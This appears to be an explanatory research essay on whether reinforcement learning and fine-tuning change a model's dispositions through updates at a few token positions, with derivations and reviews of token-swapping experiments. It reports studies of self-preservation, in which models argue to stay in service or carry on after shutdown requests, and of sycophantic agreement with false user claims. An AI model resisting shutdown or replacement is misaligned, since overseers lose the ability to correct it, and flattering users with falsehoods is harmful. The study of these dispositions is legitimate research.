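# Can Updates at a Few Tokens Explain Broad Dispositions in Language Models?

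## What does it mean to trace a disposition to a few tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Every common training method raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens in particular contexts. A disposition is a broader tendency, such as flattering users, being honest with them, or resisting shutdown, that appears throughout a model's answers and across many conversations. Whether anyone can trace a disposition to changes at a handful of token positions is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, and the answer depends a good deal on what "trace" means.

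### How training changes token probabilities

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response. At position $t$ the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out:

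$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Each sampled token becomes context for all later tokens. The same parameters also compute the distribution at every position, so an update aimed at one token changes predictions elsewhere too. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a formula for this effect.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses by making each token more probable given the tokens before it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the gradient at each position as a prediction error, the model's distribution minus the target distribution. Fine-tuning therefore updates the model at every position of an example, but by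 very different amounts. If the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.2, the update pushes that token's score up in proportion to 0.8. If the probability is already 0.99, the push is proportional to only 0.01.

In preference training, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score complete responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In both methods, people judge the response as a whole.

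In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward model or an automatic check (of a maths answer, say) gives each one a reward $R$. Training climbs the gradient of the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable in its context. The advantage $A_t$ is the expected reward just after the model chooses $y_t$ minus the expected reward just before. The update makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses that the model writes, and the sum over positions appears because the log-probability of a response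 is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The oldest version of the method uses $R$ instead of $A_t$. The advantage can replace $R$ because subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the choice at $t$ leaves the average gradient the same, since the probabilities at each position add up to one.

The formula allows a different $A_t$ at every position, but in practice all tokens in a response often share one value, because estimating a separate advantage for each token takes a second large network, the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method without a critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the response. For example, if two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the others earn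 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the two successes then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the six failures gets about −0.58. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when reward comes only at the end, filler and the decisive step receive identical credit.

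They call this a failure of credit assignment. That criticism is fair for a single response but weaker over many. At a position where the choice of token makes no difference to the reward, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, so uniform credit adds only noise there. The noise is enough of a problem that researchers keep looking for ways to weight tokens individually. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradients from the reward model.

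### Two dispositions

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that a pub quiz depends on it. The model answers Canberra when asked neutrally, but its sycophantic reply to this user compliments the quiz, confirms Sydney and adds a sentence about the city's importance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the agreement in such a reply from the praise, and counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model demonstrably has the right answer under a neutral prompt. The disposition seems to belong to the whole reply because it involves the compliment at the start, the false claim in the middle and the lack of any correction. The reply would still be sycophantic without the compliment. No single word makes it sycophantic either, since "yes" can be flattery in one conversation and correct in another. *SyPS* (2026) defines sycophancy by how a model responds to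 social cues, such as a user's confidence or distress, which no single fixed prompt can show.

The second example is self-preservation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to argue for its own continued operation, then tested it in conversations of up to eight turns. In one, the model is a university help desk during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asks for a short incident note. The model never refuses anything. Its self-preservation shows in how it keeps recommending that the university leave it available through the migration, citing its accumulated troubleshooting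 context and the risks of a transition.

Models that were not trained for this purpose show something similar. Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models the same software-upgrade decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. Most of the models argued for themselves both times in more than 40% of scenarios. They cited switching costs when they faced replacement but dismissed them when they were the successor. Some of this may come from models playing their assigned role, but whatever its source, the trait affects which arguments they choose.

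Some cases are less diffuse. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted working agents with a shutdown request in *ShutdownMod* and found that non-compliance was mostly rare, varied by model and setting, and often consisted of carrying on with the task. Issuing the next command instead of stopping is a single choice, which could depend on very few tokens.

### Two accounts of what training shifts

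On one account, training changes a few decisive token choices, and the rest of the text follows from them. Once a reply has opened with "You're right", the most likely continuation supports that opening, even in a model with no sycophantic training. The reply is coherent because each token depends on the ones before it, so we need not suppose an underlying trait. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, describes reinforcement learning in roughly these terms, as refining a small set of choices that steer the model onto lines of reasoning it could already follow. Its evidence comes from reasoning tasks, chiefly competition mathematics. Among dispositions, the best-known candidate for this kind of explanation is refusal of harmful requests, where training acts mostly on the first tokens of the reply.

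The rival account is that training shifts a shared internal state, which then influences every choice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response then makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. It also fits the finding that some internal features are active on sycophantic human text and make the Assistant sycophantic when injected. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends analysing alignment failures as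 latent behavioural states rather than prompt by prompt. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Steering experiments show that such a state can drive behaviour, but not that ordinary training works by changing it.

Comparing the original and trained models' predictions on the same text can distinguish the accounts. If a few token choices produce the behaviour, the models should agree at nearly every position, and swapping the tokens where they disagree should remove the behaviour. If a shared state produces it, the trained model should favour the trait at many positions, even in text it did not write.

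The test does not cleanly separate the two accounts. Suppose training adds 1 to the score (logit) of a trait-consistent token at every position. A probability of 0.5 rises to 0.73, while a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.0027, which hardly anyone would notice. A uniform internal change can therefore look like a few isolated changes in the output, and both accounts can be true of the same model. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from ambiguity about whether "local" refers to the internal change or to its effect on the output.

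### Four meanings of "local"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for the distinctions in this table. The labels are working labels, not terms from the papers.

| Label | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Local in decision | A few positions settle the behaviour as the model writes | Change the tokens there and see whether the finished trajectory changes |
| Local in output | The trained and untrained models' next-token probabilities differ at only a few positions | Run both models over the same text and compare |
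| Local in training signal | The loss or reward gradient at a few positions is enough to teach the behaviour | Remove the signal everywhere else and retrain |
| Local in mechanism | The model's internal computation has changed at only a few positions | Copy internal states between the models, position by position |

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) gives an example of locality in decision. It analyses more than 200,000 alternative continuations from four models to find "sycophantic anchors", which are sentences in a model's written reasoning that commit it to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. It also reports that sycophancy builds gradually during generation, so an anchor may mark where the commitment becomes firm rather than where it begins.

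*Sparse but Critical* reports sparse changes in output after reinforcement learning. It compares the next-token distributions of a base model and its reinforcement-trained versions on the same solutions to competition problems. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed them at many more positions, so training does not always produce sparse changes in output.

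A clean example for the training signal is harder to find. De la Fuente and Conmy come close with a deliberately trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a model on maths solutions with boxed answers, and it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to non-maths questions. When each training response also opened with a sentence stating the habit, the figure rose to 94.5%. They then masked the loss on the boxed answer, leaving those tokens in the text but removing their contribution to training, and the model still boxed 97.4% of the time. The positions where the behaviour appears needed no direct training. The rest of each response still carried loss, though, so the result identifies positions that training can do without; it does not show that a few are enough. (A neutral opening sentence that never mentions boxes produced 62.5%, which the two researchers cannot explain.)

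The example for mechanism involves keys and values, the vectors that a model stores for each token and that later tokens use to draw on the context. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models to show various behaviours, then had each original model generate text using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors. Sycophancy and misalignment largely carried over. In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate was 7.2%; the original model's rate was 0.0% on its own and 4.8% with all of the fine-tuned model's vectors. Much of the shift came from the vectors at a few positions, notably the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Fine-tuning had changed the weights used at every position, and the experiment locates where that change affects behaviour. The models were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the behaviours seemed to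 depend less on the stored vectors under higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

None of these kinds of locality guarantees another. The 98% figure came from training with a form of GRPO, which spreads the training signal over the whole response by giving every token the same advantage. The visible change still appeared at fewer than one position in fifty.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a maths model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the last layer's output at every position. Although the same vector was added everywhere, it changed the output probabilities mostly at the first token of the response, where it made the word "To" more likely. Placing "To" at the start of the original model's answer recovered about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. The effect was weaker in a second model.

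In Loos and Eberle's experiment, important internal changes occur at prompt tokens, where the model writes nothing. Comparing the two models' token choices in the response would show the effects of these changes but not where they occurred. Internal changes can also extend well beyond the behaviour that developers trained. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how activation differences between a base and a fine-tuned model on the first few tokens of random text reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

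It is easiest to confuse the tokens that decide a model's behavior with the tokens where training changed its output. A model might be equally likely to begin its reply to the quiz-writer with "Yes" or "Actually", both before and after training. That first token determines whether the reply is sycophantic, but training has not changed its probabilities. Training might also change dozens of word choices that don't affect whether the model agrees. So finding the sentence that commits a model to flattery does not show that training changed anything there, unless the model is also compared with the untrained version.

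## How can a change in whole responses be divided among token positions?

Dividing a behavioural change among positions takes little more than the product rule of calculus. Huang and colleagues start from a yes-or-no judgement: a person or a judge model sorts prompt–response pairs into those that show the trait and those that do not. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of pairs that show it. The strength of the disposition is then the chance that the model's response to a randomly drawn prompt lands in $\mathcal{A}$:

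$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\mathbb{1}[(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}]\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Huang and colleagues call $S$ the alignment score, but the trait need not be good. In their study of emergent misalignment, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of malicious answers.

### From responses to tokens

Take a response of two tokens. Its probability is $\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2\mid y_1)$. If training changes both factors a little, the product changes by

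$$\Delta\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2\mid y_1)+\pi(y_1)\,\Delta\pi(y_2\mid y_1)+\Delta\pi(y_1)\,\Delta\pi(y_2\mid y_1)$$

The last term multiplies two small numbers, and a first-order analysis drops it. Each of the others changes one position and leaves the other alone. A response of $T$ tokens has $T$ such terms. In the term for position $t$, the factors before $t$ multiply to the prefix probability $\pi(y_{<t}\mid x)$, which is how often the model writes exactly that beginning. The factors after $t$, summed over every continuation that lands in $\mathcal{A}$, give the chance that the finished response will show the trait once token $i$ stands at position $t$. Call that chance $q_t(i)$. The result is

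$$\Delta S\approx\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y_{<t}}\pi(y_{<t}\mid x)\sum_{i}q_t(i)\,\Delta\pi(i\mid x,y_{<t})$$

So a position contributes to the disposition to the extent that training shifted probability at that position towards tokens that lead to the trait, averaged over the texts the model might have written before it. The changes in probability at a position sum to zero, so only differences between the $q_t(i)$ matter. Let $v_t$ be the chance of the trait just before the token is chosen. Replacing $q_t(i)$ with $q_t(i)-v_t$ leaves the sum unchanged, and $q_t(i)-v_t$ is the advantage from the policy gradient, with the trait in place of the reward.

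The formula also applies to conversations. Training does not change how users write, so $\Delta\pi$ is zero for their tokens and the sum includes only the model's tokens in every turn.

This derivation applies to any trait, even a tendency to use an even number of commas, and doesn't depend on how the update came about. A small behavioural change can therefore always be explained token by token, so the existence of such an explanation is no evidence that the disposition is local. Dispositions differ in how concentrated the explanation is. A handful of positions may supply nearly all of $\Delta S$, or hundreds may supply a little each.

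### When the outcome is already settled

Because training acts on the tokens' scores, it helps to have the same result in those terms. A small change $\Delta z_t(i)$ in each token's score changes its probability by $\pi(i)$ times the amount by which $\Delta z_t(i)$ exceeds the average change. Position $t$ then contributes $\sum_i\pi(i)\,[q_t(i)-v_t]\,\Delta z_t(i)$ after a given prefix. Huang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite this as

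$$v_t(1-v_t)\sum_i\left[\pi_t^{+}(i)-\pi_t^{-}(i)\right]\Delta z_t(i)$$

Here $\pi_t^{+}$ is the next-token distribution among responses that go on to show the trait, and $\pi_t^{-}$ is the distribution among those that do not.

The factor $v_t(1-v_t)$ measures how uncertain the outcome still is. It peaks at 0.25, when the trait is equally likely to appear or not, and is 0 when $v_t$ is 0 or 1. Suppose the model in the Sydney example is equally likely to endorse the quiz-writer's error or to correct it. Before it writes anything, the factor is 0.25. Once it has written that Sydney is right, the chance of a sycophantic reply might be 0.99, which makes the factor 0.0099. A push of the same size against the same contrast then has about a twenty-fifth of the effect it would have had at the start.

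High uncertainty does not make a position important by itself. When a comma appears, it may still be very uncertain whether the reply will be sycophantic or honest, but if both kinds of reply are equally likely to have a comma there, the bracket is zero and so is the contribution.

### Do early tokens weigh more?

Huang and colleagues note that earlier tokens typically have larger prefix probabilities, because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. They link this to shallow alignment, the observation that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

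The remark is true of single prefixes, but early positions do not get more total weight. Suppose each token is a fair choice between two words. There are then two possible prefixes at position 2, each with probability 1/2, and 1,024 at position 11, each with probability 1/1,024. The probabilities add up to one at both positions, and the formula sums over all the prefixes. Huang and colleagues in effect make the same point when they restate a later theorem as an average over responses that the model writes, since sampling already draws each prefix in proportion to its probability. The one exception is that later positions get less total weight if some responses end early, because the prefixes at position 150, for example, carry only the share of responses that get that far.

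If early tokens weigh more, the extra weight has to come from the other factors, and uncertainty is the obvious candidate. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses how the expected harm of a response changes as the model writes it. The analysis implies that the uncertainty remaining after $t$ tokens, averaged over responses, can never increase with $t$. For a yes-or-no trait, this average equals the mean of $v_t(1-v_t)$. A particular response can still become less settled, as when a model agrees with the user and then writes "but".

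The size of the update may also differ between positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that gradients shrink late in a response because a model already tends to continue whatever it has begun. Both explanations fit a refusal, which usually appears at the start of a response, better than a trait that can appear in any sentence.

### The gradient at one position

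Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to the uncertainty factor. Let $q_t(i)$ now stand for the expected reward after token $i$. Young shows that the gradient of an expected score is a sum of covariances, one for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\!\big(q_t(y_t),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Young's score measures harm, which training lowers, but the identity holds for any reward. The covariance is over the tokens the model might choose at $t$, given what it has already written. If every choice leads to the same expected reward, $q_t$ is constant, so the covariance is zero and so is the expected direct gradient at that position.

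This is why uniform credit adds only noise at such positions. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is a separate term that can apply at any position.

Mishra and colleagues describe the same effect for whole prompts. If all the responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

Young defines a "harm horizon" as the smallest number of opening tokens that determine whether a response is harmful, and proves that positions beyond it add nothing to the gradient of expected harm. The condition is demanding because those tokens must determine harmfulness in every response. The theorem also covers only the direct contribution. An update from before the horizon still changes predictions after it, because the parameters are shared. Young works out this effect in an appendix, and Huang and colleagues describe it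 with a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel.

When there is no sharp horizon, Young divides the variance of the outcome among the positions. For a given prompt, each token removes some of this variance on average, and these average reductions add up to the total variance, which is $S(1-S)$ for a yes-or-no trait. A position's share is a natural measure of how much of the outcome is determined there.

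Measuring these quantities in a real model takes a lot of compute, because the only direct way to estimate $v_t$ is to stop the model at $t$ and let it finish the response many times. Wang, Li and colleagues did this for mathematics problems in *TPPO* (2026), running 128 continuations from each of nine points in about 5,100 responses. In one example, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.992. In another, a sound counting step raised it by 0.430.

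These examples were chosen as illustrations and come from mathematics, where a single wrong line can ruin an answer. They show that large jumps occur, but not that they occur for dispositions. A trained critic is a poor substitute for the continuations. At the false claim, the standard critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over the whole evaluation, it got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Wang and colleagues' improved version reached 52.7% in a controlled comparison. These results are a reason to doubt that per-token credit from such a network shows which tokens decided a response.

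### One large change and 200 small ones

Two invented models show how differently the same rise in a trait can be spread. Both write responses of exactly 200 tokens.

The first model has one important choice, between an agreeable word and a neutral one. The response shows the trait with probability 0.9 after the agreeable word and 0.1 after the neutral word. Before training, the model produces the agreeable word 30% of the time, so the trait appears in $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=34\%$ of responses. Training raises the 30% to 60% and changes nothing else, so the trait now appears in $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58\%$. The decomposition assigns all 24 percentage points of the increase to that position and none to the other 199. It is exact here because only one factor in the product has changed.

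This model also illustrates the distributions $\pi_t^{+}$ and $\pi_t^{-}$. Before training, the agreeable word appears in 79% of the responses that show the trait and 4.5% of those that do not, a ratio of about 17.5. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing a token multiplies the odds of the outcome by exactly this ratio. Here, choosing the agreeable word raises the odds of the trait from 0.34/0.66 to 0.9/0.1, a factor of about 17.5.

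The second model shows the trait if a revealing phrase, such as a hint that the assistant should stay in service, appears anywhere in the response. Each of the 200 positions has an independent 0.2% chance of starting such a phrase, so the chance of at least one is $1-0.998^{200}$, or about 33%. Training raises the chance at each position to 0.43%, which raises the chance of at least one to $1-0.9957^{200}$, or about 58%.

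| | Single choice | Scattered phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Responses showing the trait | 34% → 58% | 33% → 58% |
| Positions that change | 1 | 200 |
| Probability at each changed position | 30% → 60% | 0.2% → 0.43% |
| Rise in the token's score at each | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Largest share of outcome variance at one position, before training | 60% | 0.6% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole response | 0.19 nats | 0.20 nats |
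| Jensen–Shannon divergence at each changed position | 0.046 | 0.0002 |

To first order, all 200 positions of the phrase model contribute equally, so early tokens need not contribute more than later ones. A phrase near the start is more likely to be the first in its response, but it also matters less because another might well have followed anyway, and these two effects cancel. In a response with no phrase so far, the uncertainty factor falls from 0.22 at the first position to 0.002 at the last, but the contrast between $\pi_t^{+}$ and $\pi_t^{-}$ grows enough to compensate. The model also has no useful harm horizon, because a response without a phrase remains undecided until its final token.

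The first-order formula is less accurate here, predicting a rise of 31 points instead of the true 25, because it overcounts responses in which training adds more than one phrase. The performance-difference identity (Kakade and Langford, 2002), used in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), removes this error by taking the prefixes from the trained model and the advantages from the original one. It attributes about 0.15 points to the first position and about 0.10 to the last. Taking the prefixes from the original model and the advantages from the trained one is equally exact but reverses the two figures. For a large change, each position's share therefore depends partly on the choice of method, although the total does not.

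The phrase model isn't necessarily harder to train, either. Raising the agreeable word's score by a small amount increases the trait by 0.17 times that amount. Raising the phrase's score by the same amount at all 200 positions increases the trait by 0.27 times that amount. If some parameter raises all 200 scores together, as in the account based on a shared internal state, its gradient is the sum of the small contributions from every position.

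### What a count of changed positions can miss

Each change in the phrase model is almost undetectable at its own position, and the changes become noticeable only when added together. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the vectors that a model stores as it writes, includes a proof that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. About 0.001 nats at each of 200 positions adds up to 0.20 nats, slightly more than the single choice produces. With either model, an observer who knew both versions' probabilities would need about 15 responses, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which version wrote them.

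The number of positions counted as strongly changed depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. *Sparse but Critical* compares distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that runs from 0 to about 0.69, and in several analyses it counts a position as highly divergent above 0.1. All 200 positions of the phrase model fall far below that threshold. The single choice also falls below it, at 0.046, although training doubled the agreeable word's probability. A lower threshold could count the single choice but none of the phrase model's positions, which would make the two models look very different.

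The Qwen team also computes most of its divergences after discarding the least probable tokens, as its software does when it generates text. A phrase with a 0.43% chance would often disappear from the comparison altogether. That is reasonable if the model really does write under the same restriction, since the phrase could then never appear. It would be misleading for a model that samples from its full distribution. (The team reports that its findings of sparsity held up when it used estimates of the full distributions.)

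Counting by rank is even coarser. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) classifies a position by where the aligned model's most likely token ranks in the base model's predictions. The position is "unshifted" if that token also ranks first in the base model, and "marginal" if it ranks second or third. A rare phrase that goes from 0.2% to 0.43% does not change the most likely token anywhere, so all 200 positions would count as unshifted. The position where the agreeable word overtakes the neutral one would count as marginal.

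Two models can therefore agree at 98% of positions even if the trait comes mostly from those positions. Swapping tokens between the models is a better test than counting the positions where they differ. If the original version of the single-choice model writes the response but the one changed token comes from the trained version, the trait rises to 58%. In the phrase model, no position would pass a threshold of 0.1 or even 0.01, so no tokens would be swapped and the trait would stay at 33%.

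## At how many positions does reinforcement learning change a model's choices?

Comparing a tuned model with its untuned original, one token at a time, became popular in 2023. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took tuned chat models' answers to 1,000 instructions and checked how highly the original models ranked each token. For the smallest Llama 2 model and its chat version, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's token was among the original's top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the original's top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or part of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models' choices also became more similar as a response went on. The paper concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from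 pretraining.

Two of those three tuned models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Later studies, nearly all of them on mathematics, compare models before and after reinforcement learning alone and swap tokens between them to test whether the differences matter.

### Counting the changed positions

The most thorough count is in *Sparse but Critical*. It starts from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and two versions that went through reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. SimpleRL used GRPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and lets each update raise a token's probability further. The trained model solves problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 32 times each, and both models then predict every next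 token from the same text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at a position compares each model's distribution with the average of the two, $M_t=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}})$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_t=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M_t)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,M_t)$$

The shares given earlier come from the 2024 examination, where divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Results were similar for other models and for a set of science questions. On average, divergence is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. This pattern is much less clear in individual responses, which have large divergences scattered throughout.

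The trained model can keep the base model's top choice even where the divergence is large. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, about 30% of the trained model's top tokens were also the base model's top tokens, and more than 80% (DAPO) or 90% (SimpleRL) were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, so training mostly promoted continuations that were already plausible under the base model. Other training methods can behave differently. *Rebellious Student* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that a method called RLRT promoted tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

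Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, instead counted the positions where training changed the model's first choice of token, using text that the base model wrote. Across four pairs of models, the first choice changed at between 1.0% and 4.1% of positions, typically to the base model's second choice. At these positions, the base model's entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over tokens, was roughly 8 to 13 times higher than where the models agreed. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a small base model with a reasoning model and finds strong disagreement at about 8% of positions.

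The supervised fine-tuning that changed many more positions used 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it raised divergence along the entire response. The Qwen team takes this as evidence that sparsity is particular to reinforcement learning. It may be, but the comparison doesn't separate the training method from the source of the text, because the fine-tuned model learned to imitate another model's writing, while reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produces itself.

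Reinforcement learning also changed the weights less overall than supervised fine-tuning did. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, the relative change in the 32-billion-parameter model's weights was 0.00143 for reinforcement learning and 0.00347 for supervised fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.00136 and 0.00944. A smaller change pushes fewer positions over any fixed threshold even if it is spread evenly, so the smaller update may explain part of the sparsity.

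### Swapping tokens between the models

Cross-sampling tests whether the divergent positions account for the trained model's better answers. One model writes most of the text and the other steps in at selected points:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far, and each computes its next-token distribution.
2. If the divergence between the distributions is below a threshold, the main writer draws the next token. If it is above, the other model draws it.
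3. Both models take the new token as context, and the procedure repeats.
4. To measure the effect of a limited number of swaps, the experimenters stop swapping after that number and let the main writer finish alone.

In the forward direction, the base model generates most of the response and the trained model supplies tokens at some positions. The reverse direction switches their roles. The threshold varied between experiments, from 0.03 to 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter models. The two models often sample the same token at a swap, so the table lists the number of swaps separately from the number of tokens that differed. All counts are averages per response on the 2024 problems.

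| Trained version | Main writer | Positions handed over | Tokens that differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 75 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 51 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 410 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 258 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

Replacing 38 of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and 29 substitutions in the other direction undid the gain. On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The tokens substituted from the base model were mostly plausible, and a human reader might regard them as interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Substituting DAPO's tokens at random positions raised accuracy only slowly, so the choice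 of positions matters.

The recovery is not automatic, even though a base model that borrows enough tokens turns into the trained model. For a version of the procedure that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Qwen team proves that the mixture differs from the trained model over a whole response by at most the threshold times the expected number of positions left alone. With a threshold of 0.03 and about 900 such positions, roughly the SimpleRL case, the bound is 27 nats, too loose to guarantee anything in practice. Hundreds of sub-threshold differences could have added up, as they did in the invented model with the scattered phrase, but they turned out not to matter much for getting these problems right.

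The recovery that Akgül and colleagues report, by contrast, is guaranteed by their procedure. They had the base model write with its most probable token at every step, and substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two differed. The result matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on every pair of models, because every token was then the trained model's top choice and the output was the same response it would have produced alone.

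In a more informative variant from the same paper, Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. Everywhere else they kept the base model's token, including at some positions where the models disagreed. This variant replaced between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model on one pair and came close on another.

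### One pivot or many?

In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy rose steadily as the base model took more tokens from the RL-trained model, and fell steadily in the reverse experiment. For SimpleRL, 38 tokens raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points, or less than half a point per token. For DAPO, 280 tokens raised it by about 36 points, or 0.13 per token. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but most of the gain needed many more. This fits poorly with the idea that training changes one decisive choice and the rest follows.

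However, the curves are averages over 30 problems and many attempts at each, and an average can be smooth when the individual cases are not. If every solution depended on a single token, which came at the fifth swap in one response and the thirtieth in another, average accuracy would still climb gradually as the number of permitted swaps grew. The curves rule out a decisive token at the same early point in every response, but not a single decisive token whose position varies between responses. Testing for that would require repeated continuations from many points within the same solution.

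Results for individual problems suggest that token choices interact. In a similar replacement experiment, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found problems on which replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the RL-trained model's lowered accuracy, and replacing more restored it. Inspection suggested that, in some of these cases, the base model could not continue coherently from a token it would not have chosen. Such a token is harmful on its own but useful in combination with others, so ranking tokens by their separate effects would misrepresent it.

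*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest replication. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. It then generated answers by sampling from the base model wherever the two models had the same most likely token, and using the trained model's most likely token wherever they differed. Because of the sampling, the output could differ from the trained model's. Taking 4.0% of tokens from the trained model gave an accuracy of 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). On an easier set of problems, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The paper also divides the gain between the opening word and everything after it.

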